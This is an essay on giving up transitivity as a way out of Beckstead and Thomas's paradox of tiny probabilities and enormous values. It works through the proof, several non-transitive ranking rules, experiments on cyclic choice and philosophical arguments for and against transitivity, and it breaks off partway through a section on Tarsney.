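# Giving up transitivity: the third way out of Beckstead and Thomas's paradox of tiny probabilities and enormous values

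## The three-way choice and how it is proved

A theory of the value of uncertain prospects determines when one gamble is better than another, weighing how good the outcomes would be against how likely they are. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) proved that every such theory has at least one of three unattractive features. On a reckless theory, it is better to give up any sure good, however large, for a tiny chance of something vast enough. A timid theory permits turning down a gain, however large, to avoid a tiny extra risk. On a non-transitive theory, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Beckstead and Thomas focus mostly on recklessness and timidity. Giving up transitivity is the third way out, and what it involves depends on exactly where the proof relies on transitivity.

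### The devil's tickets

In Beckstead and Thomas's example, a person is dying and there is no afterlife, but God gives them a ticket good for one more year of happy life. The devil then offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999. The next swap is for a ticket that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², or about 0.998. Each further swap multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999.

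| Deal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | n | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of happy life | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10^n | 10^50,000 |
| Probability | 1 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999^n | below 1 in 10^21 |

Someone who accepts all 50,000 swaps will almost certainly die that night, yet it is hard to find the swap to refuse. Each swap multiplies the expected number of years (the years on the ticket times the probability that it works) by 9.99 and adds at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying.

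Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a spectrum argument. It connects two very different options by many small steps, each of which looks like an improvement. The best-known examples trade the quality of a life against its length. Beckstead and Thomas instead trade probability against the size of the payoff. They count this as an advantage because probability has a well-understood numerical scale with no natural line between "high" and "low".

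### Definitions

A prospect is a set of possible outcomes, each with its own probability. A payoff is an amount of some good gained relative to a fixed baseline, such as years of happy life for one person, lives saved, or centuries of flourishing civilisation. "Getting x with probability p" means getting the payoff x with that probability and otherwise staying at the baseline. Recklessness and timidity are always relative to a kind of payoff, so a theory could be timid about extra years for one person but reckless about the number of lives saved.

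A ranking is transitive if, whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C. It is acyclic if it contains no cycles, where a cycle is a chain of options in which each is better than the one before and the first is better than the last. It is complete if, for any two options, one is better than the other or they are equally good.

A theory is reckless if, whatever finite payoff x and positive probability p we choose, some finite payoff y is large enough that a chance p of y beats a guarantee of x. According to a theory that is reckless about years of life, 100 more years for certain is worse than a one-in-a-trillion chance of some enormous but finite lifespan.

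The definition of timidity depends on what counts as a slight fall in probability. Beckstead and Thomas settle this with a "standard of closeness", a rule for when two positive numbers count as close together. They assume only that closeness is symmetric and that every positive number has an open interval around it of numbers close to it. A theory is timid if, by every such standard, there are a finite payoff x and two close positive probabilities, p and a slightly lower q, such that x with probability p is no worse than y with probability q, whatever finite payoff y may be. By one possible standard, a 0.1% fall always counts as slight. A theory that is timid about years of life therefore implies that, for some number of years and some probability of getting them, no number of extra years makes up for a 0.1% fall in that probability.

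A theory is non-transitive if there are prospects A, B and C such that A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

Timidity, as defined, requires only that the ticket in hand be "no worse than" any replacement. Someone who responds to one of the devil's offers by calling the two tickets incomparable, and would do so however many years the devil added, meets that requirement. So leaving these pairs unranked is one way of being timid, and the proof does not depend on completeness.

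### The proof

Suppose that a theory is not timid. Then, by some standard of closeness, a finite increase in payoff can always more than make up for a slight fall in probability. That is, for any payoff x and any close probabilities p and q, with q the lower, there is some finite payoff y such that getting y with probability q is better than getting x with probability p.

Now pick any starting payoff x and any target probability, however small. Go down from certainty to the target in a finite number of slight falls, p₁, p₂ and so on to pₙ. At each fall choose a payoff large enough to make the new prospect better than the last one. This produces a chain, in which "<" means "is worse than":

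x for sure < y₁ with probability p₁ < y₂ with probability p₂ < … < yₙ with probability pₙ

The argument uses transitivity only at this step, to connect the first prospect to the last. In the philosopher Tomi Francis's plain-language account (Francis, in *Summary*), two tickets are better than one and one is better than none, so two are better than none; three are better than two, so three are better than none; and so on up the chain. For the devil's 50,000 swaps, this takes 49,999 applications of transitivity. The last prospect comes out better than the first, and since the starting payoff and the target probability were arbitrary, the theory is reckless.

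The argument doesn't depend on the devil's particular numbers. Someone could refuse a tenfold increase in the payoff for a 0.1% fall in its probability and still not be timid, provided that at every stage they would accept some larger increase or some smaller fall.

The descent can always reach its target in finitely many slight falls, even though some sequences of falls never get there. If the probability starts at 1 and each fall covers half of the remaining distance to 0.5, it runs 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and so on, and never gets below 0.5. But as Beckstead and Thomas explain in a note, by any standard of closeness there is an interval around 0.5 whose members are all close to 0.5. Once the probability is in that interval, one slight fall can take it to exactly 0.5 and another can take it below. The same is true of any other supposed barrier. (In mathematical terms, the interval from the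 target up to 1 is compact.) A theory can include a threshold that no payoff is large enough to justify crossing, but this does not reveal a gap in the proof. The probabilities just above and just below the threshold are close together, so the theory is timid.

A familiar counterexample to the transitivity of "equally good" does not affect the proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry describes 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so neighbours seem equally good, but the unsweetened cup and the sweetest one clearly are not. Every step in the devil's chain, however, is a strict improvement, so to block the proof one has to deny that "better than" itself is transitive.

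Expected value theory, the standard approach, gives each prospect a number by multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and adding the results. It ranks prospects by that number, so it is transitive and must be either reckless or timid. If value has no upper limit, the theory is reckless, since a one-in-a-trillion chance of a prize is better than a sure payoff whenever the prize is worth more than a trillion times as much. If value has an upper limit, the theory is timid, since once a payoff has 99.95% of the greatest possible value, no larger prize can make up for a 0.1% fall in probability.

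### From thesis to journal

The argument began in chapter 6 of Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis at Rutgers, which Larry Temkin directed. In Beckstead (2013), *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, a devil offers 10,000 trades, each of which multiplies the probability of the payoff by 0.9999. The thesis mistakenly puts the final chance at about 1 in 20,000, which is the figure for a factor of 0.999. With 0.9999, the chance would still be about 37%, which is hardly reckless to accept. However, the thesis notes that the argument also works with other schedules, such as payoffs that grow as cubes while probabilities fall by equal small amounts.

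Teruji Thomas later joined as co-author and contributed most of the revisions and new ideas. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute issued the first joint version, *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020), as a working paper in September 2020. In that version, Beckstead and Thomas defined a slight fall as a fixed percentage. They introduced the standard of closeness, which can vary along the scale, during later revision. The philosophy journal *Noûs* published the article online in 2023 and in print in its June 2024 issue (Beckstead and Thomas, 2024).

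Others have used the same chain to argue for recklessness, which they call fanaticism. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, combines transitivity with the premise that some fixed proportional cut in probability is always worth accepting for a large enough increase in payoff. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, remarks that denying transitivity would block the argument, then assumes transitivity for the rest of the paper. Beckstead and Thomas refer readers to Temkin's work on transitivity and say they are not inclined to give it up.

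### What recklessness and timidity cost

There would be little reason to give up transitivity if either alternative were easy to accept. The most striking objection to timidity concerns distant galaxies. Suppose that people here can either create N lives with probability p or create n lives with probability q, where N is a trillion times n and p is more than a trillion times q. Trying for the N lives is obviously better. Now suppose that a further n lives, which nobody here can affect, will exist in another galaxy exactly when the attempt at N lives would succeed. Counting everyone, the choice is between N + n lives with probability p and n lives with the very slightly higher probability p + q. If timidity is true, then for some numbers the addition of these distant lives means that trying for the N lives is no longer better.

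Russell is not persuaded by the objection, which most naturally rests on separability, the principle that adding the same faraway prospect to two options never changes which is better. Russell shows that the fully general principle is inconsistent with fanaticism, so the reckless cannot rely on it either, though restricted versions can still support them. In the published article, Beckstead and Thomas allow that modest violations of separability may be acceptable and object only to violations as drastic as this one. That seems a fair reply, but it makes the objection a matter of degree.

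Recklessness conflicts with dominance principles, which concern options that come out ahead however things go. If recklessness is true, then for any payoff x₀ there is a payoff x₁ such that a 1/2 chance of x₁ is better than x₀ for sure, then an x₂ such that a 1/4 chance of x₂ is better than x₁ for sure, and so on without end. A gamble with a 1/2 chance of x₁, a 1/4 chance of x₂, a 1/8 chance of x₃ and so on is then better than every one of its own possible outcomes. By a very plausible principle, a prospect that is better than every possible outcome of another prospect is better than that prospect, so the gamble would be better than itself. To avoid this, the reckless must either reject that principle or deny that an option whose outcome is at least as good as another's no matter what happens is at least as good overall. Beckstead and Thomas find the second even harder to accept.

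Reckless theories also lead to an obsession with infinite payoffs. If a tiny chance of some huge finite payoff is better than a sure good, the same chance of an infinite payoff must be better too. A civilisation that accepted such a theory, and was almost certain that infinite value is impossible, would still keep devoting nearly all its resources to searching for infinite value instead of building a finite utopia.

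Both of these arguments against recklessness use a slightly stronger form of transitivity that covers "at least as good as", but the galaxy argument doesn't use transitivity. So someone who gives up transitivity can answer part of the case against recklessness, but still needs to avoid timidity.

### What a non-transitive escape has to look like

Suppose, then, that each of the devil's deals is better than the one before, but deal 50,000 is not better than deal 0. The definition of non-transitivity mentions only three prospects, and three deals in this chain must fit it. Let deal n be the first deal after deal 0 that is not better than deal 0. It cannot be deal 1, which is better than deal 0 by assumption, so deal n − 1 is better than deal 0. Deal n is better than deal n − 1 but not better than deal 0, so transitivity fails for deals 0, n − 1 and n.

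For instance, someone might rank a deal above the sure year only if it has at least an even chance of working. Deal 692 works with probability 0.5004 and deal 693 with probability 0.4999. Deal 692 is then better than the sure year, and deal 693, which offers ten times as many years, is better than deal 692, but deal 693 is not better than the sure year. Transitivity has to fail at some step like this, even if it is vague which one.

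None of this yet makes a cycle, which would require deal 0 to be better than deal 50,000. Non-transitivity requires only that deal 50,000 not be better than deal 0, so the two might be equally good or unranked. In his thesis, Beckstead made the stronger claim that this way out ranks the options in a circle. That fits the principle he was using there, on which a near-certain excellent outcome is better than the long shot. Avoiding recklessness, as the published article defines it, does not require a cycle.

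On the weaker option, though, a complete and acyclic ranking has to make deal 0 and deal 50,000 equally good. Deal 0 cannot be better, since that would close a cycle, and completeness rules out leaving the two unranked. This is awkward because most people who balk at the last ticket think it is much worse than a certain year of life. Anyone who holds that view and still calls every swap an improvement has accepted a cycle.

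Dropping transitivity is not enough to escape the paradox. Beckstead and Thomas proved that a theory has at least one of the three features, but it can have more than one. For example, a collector might rank three boxes of Christmas ornaments in a cycle, preferring the first to the second for its red ball, the second to the third for its green ball, and the third to the first for its blue ball. If the collector also ranks the devil's tickets by expected years, their overall ranking is both non-transitive and reckless. To escape the paradox, a theory must violate transitivity somewhere along the chain that leads from a sure payoff to a long shot. A non-transitive theory also can't give each prospect a single numerical score and call the higher score better, because "greater than" is transitive for numbers.

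## Ranking rules that drop transitivity, worked through

A non-transitive theory can't give each prospect its own score, so it needs a pairwise rule, which ranks two prospects by comparing them with each other. Beckstead and Thomas don't construct such a rule, but some simple ones are neither reckless nor timid. The devil's tickets illustrate how these rules work and what their drawbacks are.

A comparison between two deals can depend on whether the later one could pay in circumstances where the earlier one would have failed, as well as on their odds. We can assume for now that it couldn't. For example, the reaper might pick a random number between 0 and 1, with deal n paying if the number is below 0.999^n. Then whenever deal 2 pays, deal 1 would have paid too. In a note for readers who want to keep track of the circumstances in which each prospect pays, Beckstead and Thomas suggest reading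 their definitions this way.

### Ignoring small differences in probability

The simplest rule, the threshold rule, looks at probability first. If the lower of two probabilities is at least 90% of the higher, the ticket with the larger payoff is better. Otherwise the likelier ticket is better. (If the payoffs are equal, the likelier ticket always wins.)

Each of the devil's swaps is well within that limit, so each deal is better than the one before. Deal 105 works with probability 0.9003 and is better than the sure year, which is deal 0. Deal 106 works with probability 0.8994, so it is worse than the sure year, even though it is better than deal 105. Deals 0, 105 and 106 therefore form a cycle.

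The rule isn't reckless, because it never ranks a payoff with a probability below 0.9 above a sure one. It isn't timid either, because a larger payoff always makes up for a fall in probability that stays within 10%.

The rule is very crude, though. It ranks a 90% chance of ten years and a day above ten years for sure, and a 50% chance of one day above a 44% chance of a million years. It also covers only tickets with a single prize.

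We can avoid the cycle by leaving two tickets unranked whenever their probabilities differ by more than 10%, unless one is at least as good in both probability and payoff. Every improvement then either raises the payoff or keeps it the same and raises the probability, so no series of improvements can lead back to its starting point. This version of the rule is still neither reckless nor timid, but it can't rank the sure year above the devil's last ticket.

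### Preferring the likelier winner

Another rule compares two prospects only by which is more likely to turn out better. A later deal turns out better than an earlier one if the later deal succeeds. The earlier deal turns out better if it succeeds and the later one fails, and they tie if both fail.

Each deal beats the one before it by a huge margin. For example, deal 1 turns out better than deal 0 with probability 0.999 and worse with probability 0.001. Deal 692 is the last with a better than even chance of success, so it still beats deal 0, but deal 693 loses to deal 0. More generally, every deal beats each of the 692 before it and loses to any earlier ones.

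The rule never ranks a prize with a probability of one half or less above a sure payoff, so it isn't reckless. It isn't timid either, because it always ranks a larger payoff above a smaller one if the larger payoff's probability is more than half the smaller's. Unlike the threshold rule, it applies to prospects with any number of outcomes.

It can produce cycles without any enormous payoffs. Take three dice with these faces:

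- 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 1
- 5, 5, 5, 2, 2, 2
- 6, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3

All three dice average 3.5. The die with three 5s beats the die with five 4s with probability 7/12, because it wins whenever it shows a 5 or shows a 2 against a 1. The die with the 6 beats the die with three 5s, also with probability 7/12. But the die with five 4s beats the die with the 6 with probability 25/36, because it wins whenever it shows a 4 and the other die shows a 3. This cycle is possible because the margin of victory doesn't count.

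Mathematicians know this as the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox, after a 1959 paper that applied it to comparing the strength of steel bars. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna 2018) gives a case in which the rule is sensible. A fund manager will reward a broker for choosing whichever of two portfolios earns more over the year. One yields $4m with probability 2/3 and otherwise $1m, another yields $3m for sure, and a third yields $5m with probability 1/3 and otherwise $2m. The broker should choose the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, because winning by more earns the broker nothing extra. Ignoring the margin is hard to defend when choosing between lives, since the rule then ranks a 51% chance of one year and one second above one year for sure.

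### Counting the size of the advantage, up to a cap

A better rule would give weight to the margin but stop it from growing without limit. Let the advantage of getting y rather than x be

(y − x) / (y + x)

with an advantage of zero if both are zero. Ten years instead of one is an advantage of 9/11, or about 0.82. A million years instead of one is an advantage of almost exactly 1, and no advantage is ever greater than 1. Getting nothing instead of something is always −1. To compare two prospects, multiply the advantage in each possible circumstance by its probability and add the results. If the total is positive, the prospect is better.

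For deal 1 against deal 0, the total is 0.999 × 0.818 − 0.001 × 1, or about 0.816. Every later swap has the same kind of trade-off, so the rule ranks each deal above the one before. For deal 692 against deal 0, the total is only 0.0008, and for deal 693 it is −0.0002. The ranking against deal 0 reverses at the same deal as under the likelier-winner rule, because the cap removes nearly all the difference between payoffs this large.

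Suppose that x has probability p and a larger payoff y has a lower probability q. Then y is better when q(y − x)/(y + x) is greater than p − q, which rearranges to

y > x · p / (2q − p), provided that q is more than half of p.

If q is half of p or less, no payoff is large enough. So the rule isn't reckless, and by the standard "more than half" it isn't timid. The table shows how large a prize must be to beat a sure payoff under this rule and under expected value theory (taking value to be proportional to the payoff).

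| Probability of the larger prize | Capped rule: prize must exceed the sure payoff by a factor of | Expected value: factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1.002 | 1.001 |
| 0.9 | 1.25 | 1.11 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 1.67 |
| 0.51 | 50 | 1.96 |
| 0.5 | no prize is enough | 2 |
| 0.001 | no prize is enough | 1,000 |

This pattern is more reasonable than those the two cruder rules produce, but turning down an even chance of a finite good, however large, for one sure year is still very cautious. One could naturally look for a formula that lowers the cut-off from one half to, say, one in a thousand.

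Suppose the advantage of y over x never falls as y grows and never rises as x grows. Then any rule of this type that is neither reckless nor timid will prefer some sure payoffs to a 49% chance of any finite payoff, however large. To avoid recklessness, the advantage of ever larger payoffs over some payoff x has to level off, and the same ceiling then applies to every starting payoff above x. To avoid timidity, the loss from ending up with nothing needs a ceiling too, because otherwise the possible loss would outweigh every possible gain once the starting payoff was large enough. But a gain over x can't be greater than a gain over nothing. So once x is large enough that the loss from giving it up is near the ceiling, no possible gain is much bigger than that loss, and a 49% chance of the gain can't make up for a 51% chance of the loss.

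### Regret theory and when it is transitive

The capped rule has the same form as regret theory, which David Bell and, independently, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982 to describe how people choose. Someone comparing two options imagines how they would feel, in each way things could turn out, about not having chosen the other. A function ψ(x, y) measures the elation or regret of getting x when the other choice would have brought y. It is skew-symmetric, meaning that ψ(x, y) = −ψ(y, x), so the elation of getting the better outcome equals the regret of missing it. The person prefers an option if the expected value of ψ for it against the other is positive. Peter Fishburn's skew-symmetric utility theory likewise assigns a number to each pair of outcomes instead of a score to each outcome.

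Bikhchandani and Segal (2021), in *Intransitivity in the Small and in the Large*, explain that regret theory often assumes regret aversion, meaning that a large gap between outcomes counts for more than the smaller gaps that make it up. Under the capped rule, by contrast, the large gap counts for less. The advantage of 3 over 1 is 0.5, while the advantages of 3 over 2 and 2 over 1 add up to about 0.53. Someone who wants to resist the devil's last ticket needs large gaps to count for less, so the usual psychology of regret doesn't support the capped rule.

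When gaps add up exactly, there is a function u such that ψ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y). The total for one prospect against another is then the difference between their expected utilities, so the rule is transitive. Bikhchandani and Segal (2011) proved in *Transitive regret* that regret-based preferences must agree with expected utility theory if they are complete, transitive, continuous and monotonic (so that improving an outcome improves the prospect). This holds even if regret and elation combine in a more complicated way than multiplying by probability and adding.

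*Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"* (Chang and Liu, 2024) points out that the first step of the original proof leaves out the assumption of completeness. Without that assumption, a relation on which nothing is at least as good as anything trivially meets the stated conditions and is a counterexample to the step. *Continuity and Monotonicity of Preferences and Probabilistic Equivalence* (Bikhchandani and Segal, 2024) repairs the proof by stating all the conditions in full, so the theorem stands. It does not extend to the different kind of regret in *Transitive regret over statistically independent lotteries* (Bikhchandani and Segal, 2014), where a gambler who plays roulette compares the result with the game of craps as a whole, not with each roll of dice they never saw. Some transitive alternatives to expected utility theory fit that model.

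The theorem applies to the capped rule only when all payoffs are above zero, because the formula jumps at zero. This case still shows that the rule's failures of transitivity aren't limited to gambles that will probably yield nothing.

### Same odds, different verdicts

Both the likelier-winner rule and the capped rule can rank two prospects differently even though they offer exactly the same odds. Consider three equally likely circumstances and these payoffs:

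| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Each prospect gives a one-third chance of 1, of 2 and of 3. Yet B is better than A in two of the three circumstances, C is better than B in two, and A is better than C in two. The capped rule gives the same cycle. B's advantage over A is (1/3 + 1/5 − 1/2)/3, or 1/90, and C's advantage over B and A's over C are also 1/90.

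This is a serious defect, because if all that matters is how good the outcomes are and how likely they are, it is hard to see what makes B better than A. A defender could reply that what one would otherwise have had also matters, but that may be more plausible for someone's feelings about a choice than for the value of a prospect. A small adjustment cannot remove the problem either. Bikhchandani and Segal show that if a rule adds up regrets weighted by probability and always treats prospects like A, B and C as equally good, it is expected utility theory.

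They also show that if such a rule produces one cycle, it produces cycles everywhere. Replacing any prospect's outcomes, in a tiny fraction of circumstances, with those of A, B or C gives three prospects that are almost identical to the original and form a cycle. So a rule of this type can't confine non-transitivity to the devil's long chains. Rules that combine regrets in a more complicated way can keep cycles out of some regions.

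How the tickets are connected also affects which of the devil's offers the rules accept. Suppose each ticket has its own independent draw. Each ticket's odds are unchanged, but the later ticket now turns out worse only if the earlier one pays and the later one doesn't. When both are long shots, that is nearly as likely as the earlier ticket paying at all. On the likelier-winner rule, a swap is an improvement only while the new ticket's probability of paying is above 0.001, so the rule accepts deal 6,904 and rejects deal 6,905. The capped rule stops slightly earlier, at deal 6,704.

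This doesn't make either rule timid, because the devil could keep the chain going by gradually making the falls in probability smaller. But much of the appeal of giving up transitivity was that one could accept each of the devil's swaps as an improvement, and these two rules no longer allow that when the tickets are independent.

### What people choose

Psychologists and economists have looked for cycles in human choices for decades. Their experiments record what people choose, but this can't establish which prospects are better, just as common mistakes in arithmetic don't change the correct answer to a sum. The experiments can still show whether rules like these are psychologically realistic, and in which direction any cycles run.

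The best-known study is by the psychologist Amos Tversky (1969). He used five gambles, from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, with each step adding 1/24 to the probability and taking 25 cents off the prize. He suspected that people would ignore the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, but would choose the likelier gamble when the difference was large, which is essentially the threshold rule. He screened 18 students, kept the eight who seemed prone to this pattern, and had each choose 20 times between every pair. According to the data in Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), *Violations of transitive preference*, one participant chose the larger prize in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 15% of the time. Tversky concluded that five of the eight had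 violated transitivity.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, objected that a person's majority choices can form a cycle even if her preferences are transitive at every moment. For example, a professor may always prefer the nearest meeting place but teach in a different building each day. Her ranking is transitive on any given day, but over many weeks she may choose the alumni centre over the library two-thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two-thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two-thirds of the time. Such variation can't explain every pattern of choices, however. If she chose the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time and the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, transitive daily rankings would require her to choose the alumni centre over the coffee shop at least 80% of the time.

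When Regenwetter and colleagues tested Tversky's data against limits of this kind, only one of the eight participants clearly broke them. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, updated prizes and two more sets of gambles. Again only one participant broke the limits to a statistically significant degree, on two of the three sets. Transitive but changeable preferences could therefore explain nearly all of the data. But non-transitive preferences can also stay within the limits, so the results don't show that the participants' preferences were transitive.

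Ranyard and colleagues therefore compared the transitive explanations with models that predict cycles, using Tversky's data and four replications. For six of Tversky's eight participants, a model that predicts cycles among majority choices had the strongest support. For three of those six, there was also strong evidence against transitive but changeable preferences. A model in which people weigh the difference in prizes against the difference in probabilities fitted five of the six best, and a sharp threshold fitted the other one better. Across all five studies, the weighing model both did better than the threshold model and predicted violations of transitivity for about a fifth of participants. So some people probably do have non-transitive preferences over these gambles, but they seem to be a minority, and few of them follow a rule as crude as the threshold rule.

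Butler and Pogrebna found cycles more often by designing lotteries around the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox. They asked 100 students at the University of Warwick to choose between pairs of lotteries from 11 sets of three, twice, and paid each student according to one randomly selected choice. About 26% of the choice patterns in ten of the sets were cycles, compared with 6% in the other set, which served as a control. The highest rate was 59%, in a set that consisted of a two-thirds chance of £15 (otherwise £3), a sure £10, and a one-third chance of £27 (otherwise £5). Random slips are an unlikely explanation, since 34 students produced a cycle in that set both times and the more consistent choosers cycled more.

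However, these students' cycles ran against the direction the likelier-winner rule predicts more often than with it, by a ratio of 19 to 7, so they were not following that rule. The capped rule doesn't predict the result either. For the three lotteries in the set that produced the most cycles, it gives a ranking with no cycle and puts the sure £10 at the top.

Direction matters even more in an experiment that Loomes, Chris Starmer and Sugden published in 1991, which Bikhchandani and Segal describe. Its options resemble a short stretch of the devil's chain: 4 for sure, 8 with probability 0.6, or 18 with probability 0.3, where each larger prize is won only in cases where the smaller ones would be too. A significant number of people preferred the 4 to the 8 and the 8 to the 18, but the 18 to the 4. These preferences run the wrong way for escaping the paradox, which requires accepting each step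 to a larger, less likely prize but refusing to exchange the first option for the last. Later researchers have also questioned whether these cycles reflect real preferences.

The stakes in such experiments are also small, typically below $50. Bikhchandani and Segal suspect that many cycles come from not thinking hard enough and would be rarer in large decisions such as investments or insurance. If so, people would be least likely to choose in cycles when the stakes are as large as those in the paradox.

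## Arguments for and against non-transitive betterness

Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, but they think readers could reasonably become more confident in doing so. Their paper raises new problems for recklessness and timidity but none for non-transitivity, so non-transitivity looks more plausible by comparison.

Some of those problems depend on transitivity. One is an argument against timidity that begins with a raffle offering a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A theory that is timid about lives might imply that no number of lives saved with probability 9.9% would be better. Now change the raffle so that it saves 10,000 lives with probability 9.9% and 999 lives with probability 0.1%. This is clearly an improvement, since a win almost always saves ten times as many people and at worst saves one fewer. A second change of the same kind raises the larger number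 to 100,000 and lowers the smaller to 998. After 1,000 changes, the raffle saves 10^1,003 lives with probability 9.9% and nobody otherwise. By transitivity, it is better than the original raffle, which contradicts the timid theory.

Beckstead and Thomas's paradox is another spectrum argument. Someone who rejects transitivity can accept that each change is an improvement without concluding that the last option is better than the first. They can also resist the dominance and infinity arguments against recklessness, but not the argument about distant galaxies.

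The arguments against recklessness and timidity show what each leads to if "better than" is transitive. Someone who finds those results intolerable can reject transitivity, so the arguments can still support this third option. But that person can't then use the same arguments to rule out non-transitive theories that are also reckless or timid, because the arguments assume transitivity.

Beckstead and Thomas also argue that people who are unsure which theory of value is true may have to be reckless anyway. If someone handles that uncertainty with expected utility theory, even a tiny credence in a reckless theory makes their overall preferences reckless. But the argument assumes that every theory they take seriously ranks prospects by expected utility, which a non-transitive theory doesn't do.

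### Why the relevant factors might change

The best-known direct case against transitivity comes from Larry Temkin's book *Rethinking the Good*. Handfield (2014) presents a version of Temkin's central example in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*. A pain seems worse than a slightly more intense one if it lasts sufficiently longer. A series of small reductions in intensity can lead from torture to the discomfort of a mosquito bite. Yet many years of a mosquito bite seem better than a month of excruciating torture. These three claims can't all be true if "better than" is transitive. Temkin thinks giving up transitivity deserves very serious consideration, though he doesn't consider this argument a decisive refutation.

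Temkin's explanation is that value is "essentially comparative". The factors that matter in comparing two outcomes can depend on which two they are. Duration can settle the comparison between two pains of similar intensity, but it matters much less when one is torture and the other is a mosquito bite. The devil's tickets fit the same pattern: the size of the prize settles the comparison between neighbouring deals, while the chance of getting anything at all settles the comparison between the first deal and the last. (Temkin has a spectrum argument involving probability too, but Beckstead and Thomas note that it works quite differently from theirs.)

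Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, gives an example of cyclic preferences that uses the same criteria in every comparison, so the cycle doesn't come from changing the rules. Fred is choosing between pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4 and saltimbocca, a veal dish, for $6. He likes each dish more than the one before and barely notices a $2 difference in price, but a $4 difference matters to him. Baumann scores each switch between dishes on taste and on money, and Fred prefers to switch if the sum of the two scores is positive.

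| Change | Taste | Money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza to spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Spaghetti to saltimbocca | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Saltimbocca to pizza | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

Fred's preferences form a cycle because a $4 difference matters to him far more than two $2 differences combined. Baumann thinks this can happen whenever someone has at least two criteria and one of them is non-linear in this way. If Fred cared only about taste, a cycle would be irrational.

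In the case of the devil's tickets, years of life replace taste and risk replaces price. A 0.1% fall in probability would count for almost nothing, but losing nearly the whole chance would count for more than all the small falls combined. The capped rule instead gives every 0.1% the same weight and limits the importance of large payoffs.

Baumann concludes only that such preferences need not be irrational, and he deliberately avoids claims about which options are better. His conclusion doesn't easily extend to betterness. Fred may not care about $2, but a 0.1% risk of death doesn't become unimportant because someone ignores it, and enough such risks make death almost certain.

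### Does "better" mean "has more goodness"?

A common objection to non-transitive betterness is that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better". John Broome and Michael Huemer both hold this view. Huemer argues that "A is better than B" means that A has a higher degree of goodness than B, and that a thing's degree of goodness depends only on that thing. Since "higher than" is transitive for degrees, "better than" must be transitive too.

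Temkin replies that this may be true of the traditional concept, but a new concept might fit our other ideals better. Baumann goes further and denies that options have any absolute desirability. On that view, we can only say how desirable one option is compared with another.

The objection also implies more than many defenders of transitivity want to accept. If everything had a degree of goodness on a single scale, any two things would be comparable. But many philosophers think that some pairs of goods are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. In Handfield's example from *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, Tolstoy's works are a greater achievement than Turgenev's, but neither writer's works are comparable with Tchaikovsky's. Anyone who accepts such cases needs a different reason to believe in transitivity.

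Huemer also argues directly against cycles. The threshold rule, on which the deal with the larger prize is better unless its probability is more than 10% lower, can illustrate his argument. Under that rule, deal 50 beats deal 0, deal 100 beats deal 50, deal 106 beats deal 100, and deal 0 beats deal 106. Suppose two strangers will receive either deals 0 and 100 or deals 50 and 106. The second pair seems better, because 50 beats 0 and 106 beats 100. But the first pair also seems better, because 100 beats 50 and 0 beats 106.

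A defender of cycles could say that it matters which stranger gets which ticket. Giving deal 0 to Ann and deal 100 to Bob would then be a different arrangement from the reverse, and the example would be just another failure of transitivity. But if the two arrangements are equally good, it is odd that one is worse than the alternative and the other better.

### Whether Temkin's premise leads to non-transitivity

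Handfield argues that transitivity may survive even if value is essentially comparative. The relation "at least two inches taller than", for example, is transitive but leaves people of similar height unranked. Someone 72 inches tall outranks someone 70 inches tall, but someone 71 inches tall is unranked against both. No single score for each person could capture this pattern. So options can lack scores of their own without any failure of transitivity, provided that some pairs are unranked.

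Temkin sometimes suggests that which of two outcomes is better depends on what other options are available. Handfield points out that "better than" could then still be transitive for any fixed set of options. Only inferences from one set to another would fail. If such inferences matter as much as Temkin thinks, we should also worry that A might be better than B given one set of options while B is better than A given another. Handfield thinks it more sensible to keep track of the available options than to give up transitivity altogether.

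On Handfield's argument, if options lack scores of their own, we seem to have to choose between non-transitivity and incomparability. Handfield prefers incomparability because philosophers already widely accept it and because people with incomplete preferences can more easily protect themselves from exploitation. Choosing incomparability seems right as a response to Temkin's premise. The devil's tickets are a harder case, because if we leave neighbouring deals unranked, we give up the judgement that every swap is an improvement.

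### Tarsney's theorem

Many people want to avoid recklessness because they think it is wrong to chase tiny probabilities of vast goods. Tarsney (2023) shows in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that this view leads to cycles if taken far enough.

The usual test compares a sure good with a tiny chance of a much greater one, but most real choices aren't like that. When someone is deciding whether to vote, their candidate already has a reasonable chance of winning, which their vote would raise very slightly. If they watched television for an hour instead, their evening would be slightly better whoever won. Tarsney argues that anyone who objects to chasing tiny probabilities should also object to chasing tiny differences in probability.

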